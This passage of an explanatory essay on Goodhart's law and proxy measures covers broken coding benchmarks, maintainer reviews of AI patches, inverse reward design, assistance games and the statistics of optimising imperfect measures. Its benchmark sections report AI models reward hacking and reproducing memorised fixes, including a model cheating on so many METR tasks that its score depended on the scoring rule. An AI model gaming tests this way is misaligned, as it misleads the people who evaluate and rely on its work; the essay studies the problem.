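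OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 problems are still about 16 per cent of the full set. If none of them could be solved without luck or inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent, which left little room for the benchmark to show real improvement.

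The test problems come from public projects, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. A higher score could therefore reflect better memory of the answers rather than better programming.

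OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Its automated review, with a final human check, flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and a separate team of engineers flagged 249.

Models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. At 80.3 per cent, a model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks in the whole benchmark sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from tasks they considered broken. Some of these tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company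 that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

### Tests that pass code nobody would accept

A patch can also pass sound tests and still be rejected. In open-source projects, maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, decide which changes to accept, and they care about more than whether the code runs. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared maintainers' judgements with the tests in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

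METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI models, covering 95 problems. It also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted, without telling them which were which. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR adjusted for their strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68 per cent. An approval rate of 34 per cent, for example, became 50 per cent.

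Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found signs that approval rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models it included.

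The two audits suggest different rates at which tests reject good code, but both results can be right. METR's maintainers reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. They applied a higher standard, however, and may have rejected some patches that worked. OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. Neither audit gives the rate for the whole benchmark.

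Whether the gap matters depends on how people use the score. METR accepts that benchmarks can help to compare models. But a manager who takes a score of 60 per cent to mean that a model can fix 60 per cent of real problems unaided will expect too much. The consequences could be worse in training, where a model rewarded only for passing the tests would get no reward for writing code that the next programmer can understand.

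The maintainers' verdict is also a proxy. They rejected almost a third of the human patches their own projects had once accepted, yet rated most of those patches at least 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. Careful reviewers can disagree about the final details, and they don't know which patches will cause problems in five years.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even with fixed tasks and recorded results, someone has to decide what counts as a success. This is harder when a model reward hacks, meaning it gets a high score without achieving the task's purpose.

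METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time, rather than how long the model can keep running. The model cheated on enough tasks that the estimate depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts.

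| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours, and it succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if METR counts cheating as failure, 57 per cent if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 70 per cent if METR counts cheating as success. The model's time horizon is probably below 20 hours under the first rule and probably above 20 hours under the other two.

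The choice also affects how the model compares with its competitors. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. The highest estimate is more than 20 times as long. METR said it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

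A company that wants to delegate work to a model should probably count cheating as failure, because it can't use the result. That rule is less suitable for measuring what the model can do, since cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. No scoring rule can recover those missing outcomes, just as none can show what defendants kept in jail would have done if judges had released them.

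## Attempts to do without a fixed proxy

Most of the remedies so far replace one measure with another, as when a hospital predicts illness instead of cost or a developer uses a rubric instead of a reward model. Other approaches try to avoid any fixed measure. The most familiar is to ask someone who understands the goal.

### Relying on judgement

*Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024) describes how a person with rich and subtle values can enter a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of them, which then come to dominate the person's reasoning. Nguyen gives the example of a relative who planned a long European holiday with two friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's Fitbit target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

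John and Shelley's case differs from that of the parents who choose the wrong school because of a misleading test. The parents still want a good school, and will be sorry if they find out. John and Shelley may never notice a loss, because the step count has changed what they look for. Nguyen's main objection is that people stop working out for themselves what their values mean and instead buy them "off the rack". But he does not count it as capture when people choose a proxy, monitor it and adapt it in light of their fuller values. For example, someone who counts steps all week but ignores the count on opera night has not been captured by it.

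In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller makes a related case about organisations. According to the website Rorotoko, he defines "metric fixation" as the belief that good management means replacing experienced judgement with standardised measures, then rewarding or punishing people according to the results. Kinni's *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation* repeats one of his examples, in which some hospitals appeared to be readmitting fewer patients, but about half of the drop came from returning patients whom the hospitals treated as outpatients.

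Muller wants to keep metrics and use them to inform judgement, which includes knowing how much weight they deserve and what they can't capture. *Measure for Measure*, Undark's review of his book, faults him for relying too much on anecdotes and calls his ten-step checklist for using metrics the most valuable part of the book.

Psychologists have tested expert judgement against simple formulas for decades, so there is better evidence than anecdotes on whether to prefer judgement. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 such comparisons, covering outcomes such as success in training and reoffending on parole. The formulas did about as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the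 analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts in only 6 to 16 per cent.

A formula has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same facts. But Meehl allowed for exceptions, such as when a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and someone knows he has just broken his leg. That person should overrule the formula. A judge who knows that a defendant is the only carer for two children is in a similar position.

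However, these studies have to score both sides against a recorded outcome, which may itself be a proxy. Suppose a psychiatrist and a formula each predict which of 100 discharged patients will relapse, and the hospital checks their predictions against readmissions. Thirty patients relapse and are readmitted, while another 15 relapse at home and never appear in the records. The formula flags 24 of the readmitted patients and 6 who stay well. The psychiatrist flags the same 24, 14 of those who relapse at home, and 2 who stay well.

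| | Correct according to readmissions | Correct about relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 88 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Psychiatrist | 78 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

The hospital would conclude that the formula is better. This invented case shows only that the ranking can reverse, not that it usually does. To show that the psychiatrist is better, someone would have to visit the patients at home and record who had relapsed, which is another measurement. Pointing out the record's faults is therefore not enough to defend expert judgement, because an expert who has never been checked against anything may be wrong.

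People also have to record their judgements before they can train a machine on them. The recorded judgements are then a set of ratings, with the same weaknesses as the ratings used to train AI assistants.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A designer can also write down a proxy and build a machine that doesn't take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the formula a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose formulas that produce good behaviour, judged by the true goal, in the environments where they test the robot. In symbols,

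P(formula | true goal) ∝ e^(βV),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the formula produces in testing, and β is how good the designer is at choosing formulas. The robot then works backwards from the formula to the goals that would make it a sensible choice.

Suppose a designer is building a robot that carries parcels across gardens. In the test garden, the robot can take 6 squares of path or cut across 4 squares of lawn. The designer sets a penalty of 1 for each path square and 3 for each lawn square, so the robot takes the path, which has a total penalty of 6, compared with 12 for the lawn.

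If the designer didn't mind the robot crossing the lawn, the true penalty for a lawn square would be only 1 point. The short cut would then lose 4 points, 2 fewer than the path the designer's formula leads the robot to take. Assume that β is 1 and that half of the formulas the designer could have written lead to each route. This designer would pick a formula that favours the path with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 per cent. For a designer who did mind, the probability is over 99 per cent. The formula is therefore good evidence that the robot should keep off the grass.

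But the formula is no evidence of what the designer thinks of ponds. The test garden had none, so the formula would have produced the same behaviour there whatever the designer thought of them. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to penalties of 0, 1 and 5 per pond square. In a customer's garden, it can cross 2 squares of path and 2 of pond, or go round the pond on 8 squares of path.

| True cost of a pond square | Route through the pond | Route round it |
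|---|---|---|
| 0 (the formula taken literally) | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 8 |
| Worst case | 12 | 8 |

A robot that optimises the formula as written drives into the pond. So does one that represents its uncertainty about the goal but optimises the average over possible goals. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning because optimising the average is the same as planning for a single average goal, which discards the robot's uncertainty.

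The method was tested in simulated landscapes of dirt and grass, where lava appeared only after training. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the formula literally. In one version, two sensors had always given matching readings during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as the target. Avoiding lava was much harder when the designer's formula relied on a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target, partly because that program could label lava as the target.

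Caution can also make a robot miss opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. In the garden example, the robot would still go round the pond even if it considered that ponds might be valuable, because the worst case would be the same. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

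The robot also cannot infer the true goal if none of its candidate goals resembles it. And it relies on the designer having tested the proxy carefully enough that it leads to nearly the best behaviour in training, an assumption *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) shares. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by asking for a separate formula for each environment and treating them all as evidence about one goal. If the second test garden had a pond, for example, the designer would have to account for it in that garden's formula.

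### Learning the goal by working with someone

A robot could learn more about what a person wants by watching and working with them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot tries to satisfy the human's desires rather than copy them. If it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to fetch coffee, not to want coffee itself.

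The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach. In one of their examples, a human makes two office supplies and then a robot makes many more. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would then infer that paperclips are much more valuable and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second.

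So the robot needs to know whether the person is just doing the task or trying to tell it something. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what can happen if the robot gets this wrong. A human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, which the human wants to finish as one of two shapes. The human's next block has to go on the side for shape A, but can go on the side or on top for shape B.

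Suppose the human wants shape A, the robot starts out 25 per cent confident of this, and the human puts a block on the side. A robot that thinks the human is ignoring it expects someone building A to make this move every time and someone building B to make it half the time. Its confidence in A rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40 per cent, so it still builds B. Putting the block on top would also lead to B, so the human has no move that can correct the robot, however rational it assumes people are.

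Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the human will choose moves that make the goal clear. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, so the robot infers from a block on the side that the person wants A. This fixes the problem, but a person who wanted B and put the block on the side without thinking would now get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. That is an advantage when the person can learn how the robot interprets each move, but it helps a first-time user less.

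*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended assistance games from a handful of possible goals to more than 10^400, using a version of the building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. In a study with real players, they needed fewer building actions with its help and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

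The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with during training. Simulated people who planned almost perfectly had built 96 or 97 per cent of a house after five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players came much closer, at 44 per cent. Training also needed a score, so a computer that had the house plan added a point for each correct action and subtracted one for each wrong action. The researchers therefore had a perfect measure of success during training, even though the assistant had to guess the goal.

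Nobody has such a plan for a good education or a fair trial. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, using another language model to judge whether the task is complete, or hidden tests for computer code. The judge and the tests are both proxies, and their failures are already familiar from AI assistants.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour might not reveal their goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates a person's goal from their planner, the process, including its biases, that turns the goal into actions. An observer sees only the actions, not the goal or the planner that produced them.

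Suppose a man eats cake every night. He may like cake and act sensibly. He may hate cake and always do the opposite of what he wants. Or he may have no preference and eat it out of habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching him for another year won't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program, so the explanation that the man hates cake and acts against his wishes is about as simple as the one that he likes cake and acts on his wishes. A more realistic explanation, in which he likes cake, wants to lose weight and gives in when he is tired, needs a longer program than the degenerate ones. An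 observer therefore has to assume something about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't establish.

This doesn't make the project hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. Researchers have tried to build some of them into models. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, but acknowledges that the memory model it tested is probably too simple for realistic agents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of people's errors assumed that behaviour stays the same over time, even though people learn.

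When the robot serves several people, it also has to decide how much weight to give each person's goals. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people may then act strategically. If a household robot tries to maximise the flatmates' total satisfaction, one of them might exaggerate how much they hate washing up. Fickinger and colleagues examine whether people will mislead the robot less if they lose something by doing so. But no method of inference can resolve the flatmates' original disagreement about what counts as a fair division.

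### Coherent preferences

Decision theory seems to offer a way to avoid writing down a goal, because it requires only that preferences be consistent. They must obey certain axioms, such as transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Mathematicians have proved that a person whose preferences obey these axioms acts as if maximising some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, without ever having to write that function down.

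Neth objects that the axioms don't restrict what the score rewards. Parents who rank schools by the misleading science test prefer School B to School A and School A to School C. Their preferences are transitive, but they still choose the wrong school. Neth adds that an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone.

We could require the system to learn people's preferences as well as obey the axioms. But under the conditions of these theorems, learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function, so Neth thinks this is no easier than constructing a good proxy. We would also return to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring preferences from behaviour.

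### Changing the measure or stopping in time

A more modest approach is to keep using proxies but avoid optimising any one of them too hard. One option is to use several and require good results on all of them, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a flaw in a single measure. But Neth notes that a set of proxies can still miss something important, particularly if nobody can measure it. For example, a school could raise both its reading and maths scores by cutting music lessons.

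People can also revise the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot whose owner gives it a new objective at regular intervals. In their method, as Neth describes it, each objective covers the features where extra resources would do the most and the least good, while everything else stays fixed. Suppose an extra hour of reading a week would improve pupils' education by 4 points, an hour of music by 2 and an hour of maths by 1. A school using this method would move an hour from maths to reading and leave music alone, then work out the next move once these values change.

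Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to the best possible outcome. Neth objects that the school must already know how much an hour of each subject contributes to education. If the school could measure that, it would hardly need a proxy. It also has to keep everything outside the current objective constant, which is difficult for things it can't measure.

Neth is more sympathetic to stopping early, where people construct the best proxy they can, pursue it until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They don't need to know how good things are, only whether they are improving. This approach isn't guaranteed to reach the best outcome, or even to improve anything, since things may get worse from the start. If an AI system is doing the optimising, it has to let people switch it off. Neth thinks ensuring this is difficult, but arguably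 easier than finding the ideal proxy for every situation.

His main objection is that people often can't tell whether the goal is getting better or worse. A policy's effects may be slow to appear. Pupils of better teachers earned less at first, so an official who watched their earnings might have ended a successful policy. Something else may also have caused the change. A new way of teaching may be helping pupils even if a recession worsens their job prospects.

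In the trial of drugs for extra heartbeats, researchers avoided relying on the proxy by counting deaths, a measure closer to the goal. The drugs were reducing extra heartbeats, but the researchers could stop in time because the placebo group showed how many deaths to expect without the drugs.

### In what sense proxies are necessary

A learning system can't improve without some signal it can record. The parcel robot needs its designer's formula, the Minecraft assistant needed points for correct blocks, and even a policy of stopping early needs some sign that things are getting worse. Human judgement comes closest to an exception, because a good teacher can choose the next lesson without scoring anything. But to check whether her judgement is good, a school has to compare it with something.

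People can use a proxy without choosing one number in advance and maximizing it. The parcel robot goes round the pond although its formula gives driving through it a higher score, and the researchers withdrew two drugs that were having exactly the intended effect on the proxy. In both cases the measure was evidence about the goal, and other evidence, or the lack of it, could outweigh that measure.

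## When the gap between proxy and goal changes the decision

People can rarely do without proxies, so they need to know which flaws in a proxy will lead to a worse choice. Many won't. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still shows whether its owner is losing weight, but it could mislead a boxer who has to stay under a weight limit.

### Errors too small to matter

A proxy can score every option inaccurately and still lead to the best choice if the best option ranks first, as it did on the reading test in the earlier example of three schools.

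There is also a simple limit on how much a person can lose. Suppose the proxy P and the goal G use the same scale and never differ by more than ε for any option. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option that is really best. Then

G(b) ≤ P(b) + ε ≤ P(a) + ε ≤ G(a) + 2ε,

so choosing by the proxy costs at most 2ε. The middle step holds because no option has a higher proxy score than a, and the other two follow from the limit on the errors. If the best option is more than 2ε better than every other, the proxy is certain to pick it.

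For the three schools, the inspection score was never wrong by more than 6 points, so parents who relied on it could lose at most 12 points, and they lost 10. Parents who relied on the reading test could lose at most 3 points, even though its scores were 18 to 21 points too high. Subtracting 19.5 from every reading score leaves the schools in the same order and reduces the largest error to 1.5 points, so the limit is 3 points rather than 42. School A was 10 points better than the next school, so parents who used the reading test were certain to choose it.

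Adding School D, which drills its pupils for the test, removes that guarantee. The test overstates D by 37 points, so the errors now range from 18 to 37 points and the largest possible loss rises to 19. The parents lost 15. The guarantee depends on the largest errors among the options, but people who study a measure often report its average error. The average can mislead because an option that the proxy greatly overstates is more likely to rank first.

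### Why weights often matter little

Many proxies combine several measures, and people can argue for months about how much each should count. Often the answer hardly affects the result.

Suppose a college gives each applicant an essay mark and an interview mark, and standardises them so that both have the same average and spread. One tutor adds the two marks, while another counts the essay double. If the marks have a correlation of ρ, the tutors' totals have a correlation of

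3√(1 + ρ) / √(2(5 + 4ρ)).

The last column of the table shows how often the tutors would rank two randomly chosen applicants in opposite orders if the marks follow bell curves.

| Correlation between the marks | Correlation between the totals | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 17% |
| −0.9 | 0.57 | 31% |

If people who write well also tend to interview well, two tutors who weight the writing and interview marks differently will still favour the same applicants. If good writers tend to interview badly, adding the marks cancels out most of the differences between applicants, and the remaining differences depend largely on the weights.

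The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that the choice of weights matters less as more positively correlated measures are added together. With two measures correlated at 0.3, doubling one weight produces a total that correlates at 0.97 with the equally weighted total. With ten such measures, doubling five of the weights produces a correlation of 0.99.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that formulas with equal weights predict outcomes better than experts' unaided judgement. One formula predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples, according to *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026). This would be weak evidence for the formula if most unhappy couples also had positive results, but Dawes concluded that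 couples who argued more often than they had sex were miserable, and later small studies supported his conclusion.

In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes described cases where formulas beat human judges even though he had chosen the size of each weight at random. He made sure that every weight had the right sign, which matters much more than its size because the sum of two standardised measures has no correlation with the difference between them. For example, a formula that counted a couple's arguments in their favour would be useless.

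A statistician could instead calculate the best weights from data, but Collins notes in *Model complexity* that equal weights often do just as well. Weights calculated from a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Equal weights are always slightly wrong, but they don't change from one sample to the next.

These results apply to a whole population of options, and a shortlist can differ greatly from that population. Across a city, a flat's size and its distance from the centre may be only weakly related. Among flats that cost £300,000, the large ones are mostly far out, because sellers charge for both space and location. A buyer who has narrowed the search to that price is therefore close to the case in the bottom row of the table, where weights matter most. The hospital choosing patients for extra care had a similar problem, since the weights on its three targets affected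 more patients than the programme had places for.

### Income and welfare

Leaving out a measure can also be harmless for one decision and serious for another. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) built a measure of a country's welfare from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality, and compared it with gross domestic product (GDP) per person. The two have a correlation of 0.98 across countries, but in the 13 countries they studied closely, the measures typically differed by around 35 per cent.

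Western Europe's income per person is about 67 per cent of the American figure, but its welfare is about 85 per cent, because Europeans live longer, work less and have less inequality. Most developing countries are further behind the United States in welfare than in income.

The correlation is so high because incomes differ so much between countries that an error of 35 per cent barely changes a country's position between the poorest and the richest. The same error is large compared with the differences between similar countries. We would expect a correlation of 0.98 if the errors varied about a fifth as much as welfare. Among countries whose welfare varies only a fifth as much as it does worldwide, errors of the same size would reduce the correlation to about 0.7.

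An aid agency can therefore use GDP per person with little risk to identify very poor countries. A government can't use it to decide whether to give workers another week of holiday, because GDP would reflect the lost output but not the extra leisure. But Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* points out that the welfare measure depends on the assumptions of an economic model, although the results held up when Jones and Klenow varied them.

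### What happens when people search harder

People usually use a proxy to find the option with the highest score. The more options they search, the more the proxy's errors can affect which one they find.

Suppose an employer tests applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Ability and test scores are standardised and jointly normally distributed, with a correlation of r, so applicants who score s have an average ability of rs. If the employer could see ability directly, she would hire the most able applicant. The highest scorer's ability is, on average, r times as far above the mean as that applicant's. With 100 applicants and a correlation of 0.6, the most able applicant is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and the highest scorer is 1.50 above it.

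The employer gets 60 per cent of the possible gain however many people she tests. The gain she misses grows from 0.62 standard deviations with 10 applicants to 1.00 with 100, but the gain she gets also grows, so the widening gap is not a reason to test fewer people.

Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure selects partly for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of the law and consider it unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that Bayesian statistics can largely deal with the problem by estimating the true value behind each score.

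Shrinking teachers' value-added towards the average is a correction of this kind. With the figures from the earlier example, a teacher who averages 4 points over one year has a forecast of 1.6, while one who averages 3 points over three years has a forecast of 2. A district that compared the raw averages would pick the teacher with the lower forecast. If both had taught for the same number of years, the correction would lower the district's expectations but not change its choice.

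The errors may also depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a proxy that equals the goal plus an error, where both follow bell curves. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then raising an already high cut-off on the proxy by one point raises the average goal by about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If a is 4 and b is 1, the increase is 0.8 points when the errors are independent of the goal. It falls to 0.71 when c is 1, which means the proxy tends to overstate how good the better options are. It rises to 1 when c is −1.

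In this setting, the correlation between proxy and goal weakens among the highest scorers, even though average quality keeps rising with score. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, their scores will be similar, and most of the differences in their work will come from other things. She may then find that the scores hardly predict her employees' work and wrongly conclude that the test is worthless. To judge the test, she would need to know how the applicants she rejected would have done.

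### Rare but very large errors

Suppose another test measures ability perfectly, except that a scanning fault adds several hundred or several thousand points, at random, to 1 record in 1,000. An employer who tests 10 applicants will almost always hire the most able one. An employer who tests 10,000 can expect about 10 faulty records, and one of them will almost certainly have the highest score. On average, the person hired will then be no more able than the other applicants, because the fault is equally likely to affect good and bad applicants.

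The table compares the two tests. It shows how far above average the chosen person is, in standard deviations.

| Applicants | Ablest applicant | Hired using the ordinary test (r = 0.6) | Hired using the faulty scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 0.00 |

With the ordinary test, a wider search always helps. With the faulty scanner, it helps at first and then undoes its own gains.

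The scanner is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of the goal and have a sufficiently heavier tail, demanding ever higher proxy scores eventually gives results no better than picking at random. If the errors have light enough tails and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average value keeps rising without limit as the required score rises.

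*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) roughly estimates how selective someone can safely be when using a proxy to choose among options. The answer depends on whether the proxy's errors follow a bell curve or a power law, a heavy-tailed pattern that researchers have reported in language, networks and economics. Under a power law, selecting fewer than about the top 14 per cent of options can be counterproductive even if the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under a bell curve, the paper's approximation implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until someone selects about 1 option in 50 billion. Correlation is the usual evidence for a proxy, but it doesn't show on its own how selectively someone can safely use that proxy.

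A proxy's errors do the most damage when they are largest for the worst options. Suppose badly run investment funds make wild bets. Most of these funds lose money, but the fund with the highest return this year is probably one whose bet paid off, so an investor who picks it will probably get a badly run one. Majka and El-Mhamdi list this as one of four possible outcomes of optimizing a proxy as far as possible.

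| Outcome | What happens to the goal | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | The goal has heavy tails and the errors don't |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, but the proxy stops being informative among top options | The goal and the errors both follow bell curves |
| Weak | It levels off below its maximum | The errors have heavy tails and are independent of the goal |
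| Strong | It falls to its minimum | The errors have heavy tails and are largest where the goal is low |

In their example of the strong form, doubling an already high cut-off reduces the average goal to a quarter. With a lighter-tailed error, it can fall to a sixteenth, because an extreme error is then a surer sign of a very bad option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case in which the goal falls without limit. The errors in that case average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, so an auditor who checked only those two figures would miss the problem.

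Kwa and colleagues also examined two publicly available reward models. The models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. This is reassuring only if the errors are also independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. If the errors do depend on quality, that could explain why quality still fell when other researchers optimized strongly for reward model scores.

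### New options and people's responses

A wider search can also go beyond the fixed set of options considered so far and find some unlike any that people used to check the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Suppose h hours of homework a night add 10h − h² points to what a pupil learns in a year. Among pupils who do up to an hour, each extra half-hour adds more than 4 points. A school that extended this pattern would expect ten hours to add over 80 points. Ten hours would actually add nothing, because each hour after the fifth reduces the total gain. The school's data were accurate, but they covered only a range where the curve is almost straight.

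A measure can also stop working outside its normal range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Its readings may predict damage well on most days but not during the worst storms. More data from ordinary days wouldn't reveal the problem.

A correlation can also disappear because someone acts on it. Children who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because they know more. If a teacher trains them in test technique, their scores may rise on both without any change in what they know. Reward models that favour long answers may have the same problem, since Gao and colleagues suggest that good answers may be longer only because they are more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal form of Goodhart's law. Prentice's criterion for surrogate endpoints, from the section on health, is a way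 to test for it.

Intervening can change the goal as well as the measure. Building many wind turbines in one place can slow the wind the builders counted on. Harford advises researchers to ask couples about their relationship before asking them to count arguments, because the counting may provoke a crisis. One woman decided to file for divorce after doing the calculation.

Other people may also respond to a proxy for their own reasons, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the adversarial form. The bounty on rats in Hanoi gave people a new reason to produce tails, but a proxy can fail even if nobody pays for results. Suppose an estate agent knows that a buyer will choose the flat with the largest advertised floor area. Some advertisements count the balcony, regardless of the agent's commission. He can choose which flats to show so that those with the most exaggerated areas are also the ones that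 earn him the most. The buyer will then pick one of those, although the agent hasn't altered any advertisements.

Software that influences people can create similar problems even when no one is trying to exploit it. A system that recommends videos may change what its users want to watch. Maier and colleagues point out that this effect grows with the system's influence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore argue that testing such a system on fixed past data isn't enough, because the data can't include reactions to recommendations the system hasn't yet made. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) adds that the online environment and current business practices make these failures worse.

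### What a proxy leaves out

A proxy can also lead to harm just by leaving out something valuable that competes for the same resources, even without measurement error, new options or dishonest people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model of this, and Neth later revised the conditions under which the omission leads to harm.

Neth's example has two features, which he calls happiness and beauty, but they could equally be reading and music at a school. Suppose that reaching level x in reading takes 2^x hours a week and reaching level y in music takes 2^y, so each further level takes twice as long. The school has 20 hours, which means that

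2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The true value of the education is x + y, but the school measures only x.

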